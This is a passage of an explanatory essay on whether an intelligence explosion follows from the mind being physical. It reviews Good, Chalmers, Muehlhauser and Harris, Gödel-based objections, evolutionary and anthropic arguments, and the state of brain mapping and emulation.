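# Does the Singularity follow if minds can be explained by science and engineering?

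## The argument and what "inevitable" could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines become better than people at designing machines. Each generation of machines then builds a more intelligent one, until they far exceed any human mind. Many writers call this an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and its defenders and critics have argued ever since over when such a process might begin, how fast it would run and whether people would survive it. They also disagree about how confidently anyone can predict it. On one view, the Singularity follows almost automatically if the human mind is a physical system that science can explain and engineers can copy, and if there is enough money to do the work.

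Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated this view most boldly when he wrote that an intelligence explosion "follows from physicalism and scientific progress and not much else". Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind is, or depends wholly on, physical processes. Muehlhauser asked why Democritus and the other ancient Greek atomists had not predicted an intelligence explosion. As materialists, they had to believe that human intelligence came from mechanical systems inside the body. They could have inferred that scientists would one day understand those systems if science kept advancing, and that people who understood intelligence could improve it, then use the improved intelligence to improve it again. He suggested that they may have failed to imagine intelligence moving from the brain to a faster and more reliable material.

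Muehlhauser compared the idea to natural selection, which follows necessarily from heritability, variation and selection but still took people a very long time to notice. That comparison sets a high standard, because natural selection occurs wherever organisms vary, pass on their variations and survive at different rates because of them, and nobody has to check any further fact. (How much of the diversity of life it explains is a separate question, which Darwin needed a great deal of evidence to settle.) Muehlhauser did mark his remarks as speculation, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" come shortly afterwards. Most of the dispute is about whether the Singularity merely may happen or follows from the claim that science and engineering can explain minds.

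### Good's argument and its popular version

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketched a route. The main problem, he wrote, was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and a further small percentage increase in cost would take them to a baby Newton and better. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than anything that had happened before in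 any science.

The widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

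Good left one step unstated, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplies in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed that first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, provided that every machine does what it is capable of doing.

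Good, who first set out the argument, applied "unquestionably" only to what would happen after an ultraintelligent machine existed. He was much less sure that anyone would build one, calling it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978 as the date, but he conceded that he might be wrong and that machines might have a ceiling, which would leave them superb at retrieving information and uninspired at everything else. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

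Half a century later, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris brought the argument to a large public in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). Harris said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, "much less inevitable", must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, which the brain shows to be possible. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is their most valuable resource and they want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer. The third is that humans do not stand at or near the peak of intelligence. Harris argued that progress would stop for good only if something destroyed civilisation as we know it, and that its pace is irrelevant because any progress, if it continues, will eventually produce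 superintelligent AI.

### The five steps

Laid end to end, these arguments form a chain.

1. Minds are explicable: a mind is a physical system, and science can explain how it works.
2. If science can explain a mind, engineers can build one.
3. If engineers can build one and the incentive is large enough, somebody will.
4. Engineers who can build a mind as good as ours can also build a better one.
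5. Better minds design still better minds, and do so fast enough for the sequence to run away.

The premise that minds can be explained bears directly on only one of the later inferences, that minds can therefore be built. If thinking depended on something non-physical, engineers might be unable to reproduce it. Physicalism removes that obstacle. Good linked explaining and building even more closely, holding that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

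Physicalism has much less to do with the rest. Whether anyone builds a mind depends on what it costs, who wants it and who forbids it, and a physicalist can expect that nobody will ever fund it. Whether engineers can get past the human level depends on where humans stand in the range of possible minds, and physicalism could be true even if we stood at the top. The runaway sequence depends on how quickly designing minds gets harder as the minds get better. Even if all minds are physical, each improvement could take ten times the effort of the last, and the sequence would soon peter out.

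Muehlhauser's second ingredient, scientific progress, takes us from a mind that science could explain to one that science has explained. Everything else the argument needs has to fit under "not much else", which covers more than the phrase suggests. For example, he also says that the Greeks had good evidence of plenty of room above human intelligence. That is an observation about the world, and it doesn't follow from the thesis that minds are physical. The appeal to money supports only the step from buildable to built, because a large reward gives people a reason to attempt something.

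Harris's three assumptions also don't imply a Singularity. The assumption that intelligence is physical information processing supports the step from explaining minds to being able to build them. The assumption that we will keep improving our machines supports the claim that we will build them, and the assumption that humans are not near the peak of intelligence supports the claim that machines will surpass us. None of the three concerns runaway improvement, and Harris says only that we "risk" an intelligence explosion once machines can improve themselves. If his assumptions are true, we will have machines more intelligent than any person at some unknown date, but those machines could still improve as gradually as most technologies do.

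### What the word "Singularity" covers

Part of the confusion comes from the word "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity in human history. But they describe two different scenarios, one in which the superintelligence is a machine and one in which it belongs to people who have merged with their technology. Good's argument is mainly about machines.

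Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" that differ in strength. In the loose sense, a singularity is any period in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have meant something like this in July 2026, when he said that the singularity was under way but described it as a continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. The moderate sense, which Chalmers regards as the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones.

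In the strict sense speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers illustrates it with an argument that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, as the designers themselves experience time. Once the designers are machines running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. The series

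2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

adds up to four years, within which there would be infinitely many doublings. If each doubling also brought a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. Known physics rules this out, as Chalmers says, because no physical process can go on speeding up for ever. The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are also logically independent, so either could happen without the other. A critic who shows that nothing grows to infinity has refuted the strict sense only, and Good's version needs no infinities.

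### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restates the argument so that an opponent can see exactly what to deny. He first defines three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond that, say, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. These definitions require a common measure of intelligence for very different systems. Chalmers assumes there is one for simplicity, but he also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with particular abilities such as programming. His definitions do not count speed as intelligence, so a machine that thought like an average person but a million times faster would not be AI+.

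The argument then has three premises:

- There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Together they imply that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. The equivalence premise covers everything in the five-step chain up to building a human-level machine. The extension premise covers the step beyond human level, and the amplification premise covers the runaway increase in intelligence after that.

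Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose both to be conservative, since many advocates of the singularity expect the whole process to take decades, and some would allow only days for the final stage. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention: a nuclear war might wreck the technology, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial (there will be a singularity unless something prevents it). If engineers lack the ability to build AI, that is not a defeater, and the premise is false. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as a shortage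 of resources, which could count as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

Money is relevant to the defeaters, though it is not part of these premises. A large enough reward makes disinclination less likely, but it offers no comparable protection against a nuclear war.

### Three strengths of "inevitable"

People who call the Singularity inevitable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

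In the strongest sense, "inevitable" means that the Singularity is *logically entailed*, so it would be contradictory to accept that minds are explicable and deny that an intelligence explosion will come. Muehlhauser's "follows from", which he models on natural selection, suggests this reading, although "not much else" allows for other premises.

A weaker claim is that the Singularity is *certain given the incentive*. It holds that people will get something this valuable if they can, because they want it, and doesn't rely on deducing the future from the nature of mind. Harris comes closest to this when he says that we will go on improving our technology "if we are at all able to". The certainty depends on that ability and on his other condition, that nothing interrupts us.

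Chalmers claims only that the Singularity is likely absent defeaters. His conclusion follows logically from his premises, but he presents those premises as plausible and says he is not offering knockdown arguments. In 2010 his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Unlike entailment, likelihood also weakens over a chain of inferences. As an illustration, if each of the four inferences after the premise that minds can be explained had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 66 per cent likely.

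Critics therefore need a different argument against each claim. A single coherent story in which minds are physical and no explosion occurs is enough to defeat entailment. To defeat certainty given the incentive, a critic has to show how people could want something badly, face no interruption and still fail to get it. Chalmers's claim is much harder to refute. A global ban on AI research would not refute it. Neither do missed dates, such as Good's 1978 or the singularity by 2021 that Yudkowsky forecast in 1996 and no longer endorses, because "before long" allows for centuries. A critic has to show that one of the premises is improbable or wait centuries to see whether the prediction fails.

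## Whether an explicable mind is a buildable mind

Chalmers gives two arguments, one from the brain and one from evolution, for his equivalence premise that there will be human-level AI before long. Both assume that ordinary physical processes produce human intelligence, but neither requires a theory of how they do it.

### Copying the brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
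- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain differently. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. If behaviour is what makes something intelligent, the last premise is therefore close to true by definition.

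Chalmers supports the premise about our future capacity in two ways. He says that a simulation can in principle follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so it can follow anything made of them. This doesn't establish when we could simulate a brain, since simulating every particle in one might take more computing power than anyone will ever have. To argue that we will be able to do it "before long", he relies on the steady growth of biological knowledge and of our ability to simulate living things. In his 2012 reply to critics, he allowed until the end of this century for simulating cells and their connections, another century for anything else in the brain that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants" estimates. Some philosophers make the more basic objection that a computer could never copy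 the brain, or that the copy would not have a mind.

### Gödel's theorem and non-computable physics

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can do everything a mind can do. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove such a falsehood. The formula is therefore unprovable, and since that is what it states, it is true.

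Lucas then applied the theorem to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions, and someone could write them all down as rules and axioms. Every machine that does arithmetic consistently therefore has a Gödel formula, which it cannot produce as true but a person can see is true. Engineers could add the missing formula, but the enlarged machine would have a new one. Even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding such formulas endlessly would have its own Gödel formula.

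The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the formula is true. To do so she must know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the system can prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel formula is true. A person may be able to establish only the same conditional about the system that captures her own reasoning. That system might be as complex as the brain, and we have no reason to think that people could inspect it and tell that it was consistent.

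The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, and Chalmers takes one version from Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) more seriously because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Imagine a mathematician who assumes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She knows that she reasons soundly, so F must be sound. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must be sound too, so its Gödel formula must be true. F′ cannot prove that formula, but she has just established it, using only the resources of F′. She concludes that she is not F, and the same reasoning rules out any other formal system.

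Chalmers blames the assumption that she knows she is sound. Adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. His proof uses the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" and a reasoner who can do arithmetic and simple logic, knows which beliefs follow from which, and asserts its own consistency. The reasoner can work out that, if it is consistent, it does not believe the sentence, which makes the sentence true. Since it asserts that it is consistent, it comes to believe the sentence, and so contradicts itself.

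Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction arises only when the reasoner may hold beliefs about anything. He confines his argument to claims that a particular computation will never halt. The paradoxical sentence isn't such a claim, so a reasoner can trust its own judgments about halting without contradiction. This answers the charge of paradox, but it doesn't establish that human mathematicians know infallibly that their reasoning is sound, even on this narrow subject. If they have only well-founded confidence that it is, they could still be computers.

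Even if Lucas were right, it would matter little for an intelligence explosion. He grants that engineers can build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and that a machine may outdo people in nearly all respects. He denies only that one machine could simulate every piece, and he admits that the question it fails on is a "rather niggling" one. Good's argument requires only a machine that is a better engineer than any human, and a machine with that single weakness could still be one.

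Penrose thinks that human understanding depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and suggests that they occur in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarised Penrose as holding that people need new physics both to understand natural minds and to build artificial ones. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, or any kind of computer. If the brain uses non-algorithmic physical processes, engineers may be able to use them too. Lucas had listed this possibility among the objections to his own argument. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, described his aim as showing that minds were not Turing machines, the idealised digital computers of mathematical theory.

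Chalmers's reply leaves it possible to build a mind even if Penrose is right. But simulating a brain on a digital computer would not work, and the builders would have to wait for physics that nobody has yet. The premise that we will manage it "before long" would then lose most of its support.

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord raised the related worry that a machine limited to ordinary computation could never create one that goes beyond it. Chalmers answered that this is true only of a machine that exchanges only digits with the world. A machine that could observe and handle physical materials might assemble a device that used the non-computable process. He gave a similar answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it might work through something like a network of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are networks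 roughly like this, although they run on ordinary digital computers.

### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer might reproduce human behaviour but denies that this would give it a mind. Bishop retells Searle's Chinese room thought experiment in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. A man who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are perfect, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough to produce meaning.

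Chalmers thinks Searle's Chinese room argument fails, but in discussing the singularity he sets it aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. This is fair here, because an intelligence explosion depends on what machines can design. If the man in the room handed out plans for a faster chip, the chip would work whether or not he understood them. Searle's argument does bear on whether the machines would be conscious, and so on whether such a future would be good for them.

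Bishop disagrees. He combines Searle's and Penrose's arguments with his own, that if running a program could produce consciousness, every rock and teacup would be conscious too. He says the three arguments together show a "humanity gap", so a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, and the singularity will never come. But two of the arguments don't imply that machines will perform worse than people. Searle assumes that his room answers perfectly, and the argument about rocks concerns only consciousness. Bishop's gap in ability therefore depends on Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which has the difficulties described above.

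Chalmers offers a grid that makes these disputes easier to sort out. It asks what it takes to simulate human action, to produce conscious awareness, and to explain that awareness. The possible answers to each question are that computation is enough, that physics beyond computation is needed, or that even physics is not enough. Chalmers places Searle on the grid tentatively, and adds the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who defended dualism.

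| | To simulate human action | To produce awareness | To explain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Computation | Computation | Computation |
| Searle | Computation | Physics | Physics |
| Penrose | Physics | Physics | Physics |
| Chalmers | Computation | Computation | More than physics |
| Eccles | More than physics | More than physics | More than physics |

Searle and Penrose both accept that the mind is a physical phenomenon that science could explain. Searle thinks a computer can copy the mind's behaviour but not its awareness, while Penrose thinks it cannot properly copy even the behaviour. Only Eccles holds that physical engineering could not reproduce what people do. Chalmers regards this objection as perhaps the most important and finds little evidence for it, though he doesn't consider the matter settled. He himself denies that physics can explain consciousness, yet he still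 expects human-level AI.

### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce AI before long. Evolution works without foresight, so people who plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

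Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identified a gap in this reasoning, which assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it evolved, just as everyone in a poll of lottery winners will have won, however long the odds were. Our existence therefore shows that nature can make a human mind, but not that doing so is easy.

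How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers have not settled that question. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence already favours the outcome with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and the odds become even once you learn it.

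If we apply only the Self-Sampling Assumption to evolution, we can learn nothing about how hard it was from the fact that we evolved. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this approach. But it would outweigh almost any biological evidence that evolution was hard, and by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. It seems safer to assess the biological record without the Self-Indication Assumption.

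The selection effect does not undermine all the evidence from evolution. Every step leading to humans must have happened at least once for us to be here, but our existence did not require similar steps in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals was probably not a freak event, though they add that the worm may have had some rare feature that made the later developments possible. No other lineage has gone from a crow's level of intelligence to ours, but humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche first.

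The timing of evolution is harder to interpret. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which can support life for perhaps 5.5 billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched how long a planet stays habitable. Carter thought it most likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than that to evolve, and that we were lucky.

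His model also limits how many hard steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and we hear only from those who succeed. They spend about the same time on each hard lock, even if one would normally take a million years, and they have about that much time left at the end. Earth had roughly a billion years left when humans appeared, which suggests only a few hard steps. If there had been seven, only 21 per cent of the planets like ours that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is somewhat encouraging for AI engineers, although there is no limit on how hard a single step could be.

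In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), the geomicrobiologist Dan Mills and his colleagues question whether there were any hard steps and propose an alternative model without them. If they are right, Carter's case for the rarity of intelligence fails, but so far they have described a possible history without measuring the odds.

Even if intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, engineers would still need a way to produce it. The obvious one is to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could take shortcuts, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it shaped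 other traits, such as immune systems. These shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but Shulman and Bostrom saw no way to tell which.

Without that estimate, the argument has to rely on the claim that a problem solved by blind search cannot be very hard for clever people. This may be true, but the evidence has to come from what engineers have achieved, because the history of life is not evidence of their skill. Shulman and Bostrom judged that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. Chalmers then gave it a secondary role and based his case mainly on emulation.

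### Explaining a mind and producing one

People who argue from "science can explain the mind" to "engineers can build one" often conflate three claims: that an explanation exists, that humans will find it, and that someone can produce a mind.

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks consciousness has an explanation that we will never find. In his view, some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but human minds cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, much as a dog cannot learn algebra. He calls this limitation cognitive closure. If he is right, physicalism is true, but science will never explain the whole mind. That would weaken Muehlhauser's appeal to scientific progress, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building an intelligent machine. McGinn's claim is about consciousness, and a sufficiently close copy of the brain could reproduce intelligent behaviour even if its makers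 didn't understand why it worked. Chalmers suggests that if the problem of consciousness is too hard for humans, their superintelligent successors might make progress on it.

Machine learning shows the difference between explaining a system and producing one. Engineers choose the general form of a network, a measure of its errors and a large set of examples. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the errors. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Bishop describes a network that Google's researchers trained in 2012 on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube, and that learned to pick out cats. Other researchers later found that they could make image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The same alteration often made a second network, trained on different data,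 misclassify the picture too. Bishop argues that a system that understood pictures would not make such mistakes, and he takes this as support for Searle. The mistakes also show how little the builders understood the working networks they had made, because other people had to experiment on the networks to find out how they failed.

Engineers can produce a capacity without being able to explain it, just as parents produce human-level intelligence by having children without knowing how that intelligence works. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that nobody could design a greater-than-human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, and that machine learning might take a route unlike human thought. For the same reason, Good's belief that the designers would need to understand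 more about the brain or human thought now looks too strong.

Being able to explain something isn't enough to build it, either. Physicists can explain how the Sun shines, but nobody can build a star. Biologists understand natural selection well, yet on Shulman and Bostrom's figures the computing needed to reproduce its results was far out of reach. A person can therefore consistently think that consciousness will always be a mystery and still expect machines that outthink us, or expect a complete science of the mind and still doubt that anyone will ever build a mind.

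## Whether complexity puts the mind out of engineers' reach

Many people who accept that the brain is a physical system still think it is too complex for anyone to build. Some mean that the brain contains so much detail that scientists will take a very long time to understand it. Others mean that making a mind involves computing problems that get harder much faster than computers get better. Answering the first objection doesn't answer the second.

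### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the objection about the brain is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. It responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that nobody could write the software for it without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding would not grow exponentially the way the power of computer chips had. Breakthroughs in brain science come at unpredictable times, and a new theory sometimes makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated.

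AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline of the article, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. In his view, duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the brake, because even a good scan is useless to people who don't know how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays the article's analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

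AI Impacts objects that the argument contains no measurements, so nobody can tell from it whether progress will be too slow to meet a particular date. The total time depends heavily on the strength of the brake. If each step in understanding the brain took 10 per cent longer than the last, ten steps would take about 16 times as long as the first. If each took twice as long as the last, the ten would take 1,023 times as long as the first. Even a strong brake would only delay the result, and Allen and Greaves themselves supposed that a singularity might one day occur, though a very long time from now. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Kurzweil's date than to Chalmers's "before long", which allows for centuries.

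### What the size of the genome shows

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is simpler than it looks, because the genome limits how much information can go into it. He was replying to people who thought that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which a computer can store in about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports Kurzweil's estimate that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. Kurzweil did not propose to work out the brain's design from the genome, and he agreed with his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, that this would be impossible.

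Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, attacked the argument before Allen and Greaves wrote. He said that a small amount of starting information doesn't limit the complexity of what develops from it, because later interactions add more. He added that the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that operating systems and computer games must be simple, and that someone who built a perfect copy of the processor would still have to get the software from somewhere.

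Kurzweil had granted part of this years earlier. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he estimated that a description of the brain's connections alone would contain a million times as much information as the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness, and that the brain then organises itself as the person encounters the world.

A short recipe can produce something intricate. A one-line formula generates the Mandelbrot set, whose edge reveals new detail at any magnification. Engineers who want to copy a finished brain have to reproduce its intricacy, so the genome's small size doesn't help them. It is more relevant to engineers who want to start with a simple design and let it learn. Much of the detail in a particular brain comes from chance and that person's experience, and these engineers would not need to reproduce it.

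But the genome functions inside a living cell, and engineers would need a substitute for everything the cell contributes. They would also have to find the recipe. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible recipes of that length, and engineers could know that one of them works without knowing which.

Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeated a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers answered that cortical neurons of the same type share a general form but differ individually in ways that matter. Neuroscientists have not agreed on what a repeated cortical module would compute, according to *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, an abstract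 from CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

### How far brain mapping has got

Brain mapping is a partial test of the complexity brake. A connectome is a full map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed what researchers had mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses.

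| Animal | Largest map by autumn 2025 | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten whole nervous systems | All |
| Fruit fly | A whole female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord | All |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | 0.2 per cent |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 identified cells, including 104 fully checked neurons | 0.00007 per cent |

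The mouse sample, from a project called MICrONS, contains almost as many neurons as a fly's entire brain, which has roughly 140,000. Researchers have checked only a small fraction of the mouse neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary by the company that coordinated the review, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human brain would still cost some $86 billion to map.

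Correcting the software's mistakes used to be the main expense. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for the corrections. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that correcting the map of a whole human brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, which is a year's full-time work for some 150 million people. Better AI software has since reduced the cost of corrections to roughly that of the images, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

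A wiring map leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscopes reveal little about which chemicals a neuron releases or which receptors and ion channels it has, and these affect how strongly neurons influence one another. The map also doesn't show neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 1 per cent of the mouse's. Recording also faces physical limits that mapping doesn't, because researchers have to keep the animal alive, whereas they can map dead tissue as slowly as they like.

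The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only some of its basic behaviours. Results for the fly are more encouraging, as models built from its wiring have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. A connectome is evidently more useful than Allen and Greaves's bird diagram, though it is far from an emulation.

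The evidence that the brain's complexity slows research is therefore mixed. Mapping has sped up, but researchers still don't know which biological details an emulation must include, and the list of candidates is long. Progress on that question may also be slow simply because few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

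Allen and Greaves's claim that the software would require a deep understanding of cognition is weaker, since machine learning doesn't require one. Language models are progress towards creating an equivalent of the mind from scratch, because they reproduce a good deal of human behaviour. However, as Max Schons says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, they don't process information with the brain's architecture.

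### Complexity as a mathematical barrier

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Allen and Greaves. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. They say that people are complex systems, and that no model we can make, with or without computers, will capture their behaviour. They also say that nobody will build the models a machine would need to act intelligently in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, which are, roughly, those where even a very long record of the past may not reveal the pattern of what comes next.

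Theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but they do not show that a training procedure can find such a network. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right to reject the common reply that appeals to these theorems.

A better reply is that a machine can be intelligent without being able to predict what a particular brain will do. A weather simulation diverges from the real weather within weeks, but it still produces realistic weather. An emulated brain could diverge from the original in the same way and still think just as well. People also manage in open-ended environments with only rough models of them. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith must explain why machines could not do the same.

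### Problems that outgrow computers

The objection about computing starts from the fact that some problems get harder very quickly as they get bigger. Suppose you want to find the most valuable set of items a van can carry by checking every possible set. Each extra item doubles the number of sets. With 40 items there are about 1.1 trillion sets, which a computer that checks a billion a second can finish in about 18 minutes. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about 10 more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If computers doubled in speed every two years, you could add one item every two years.

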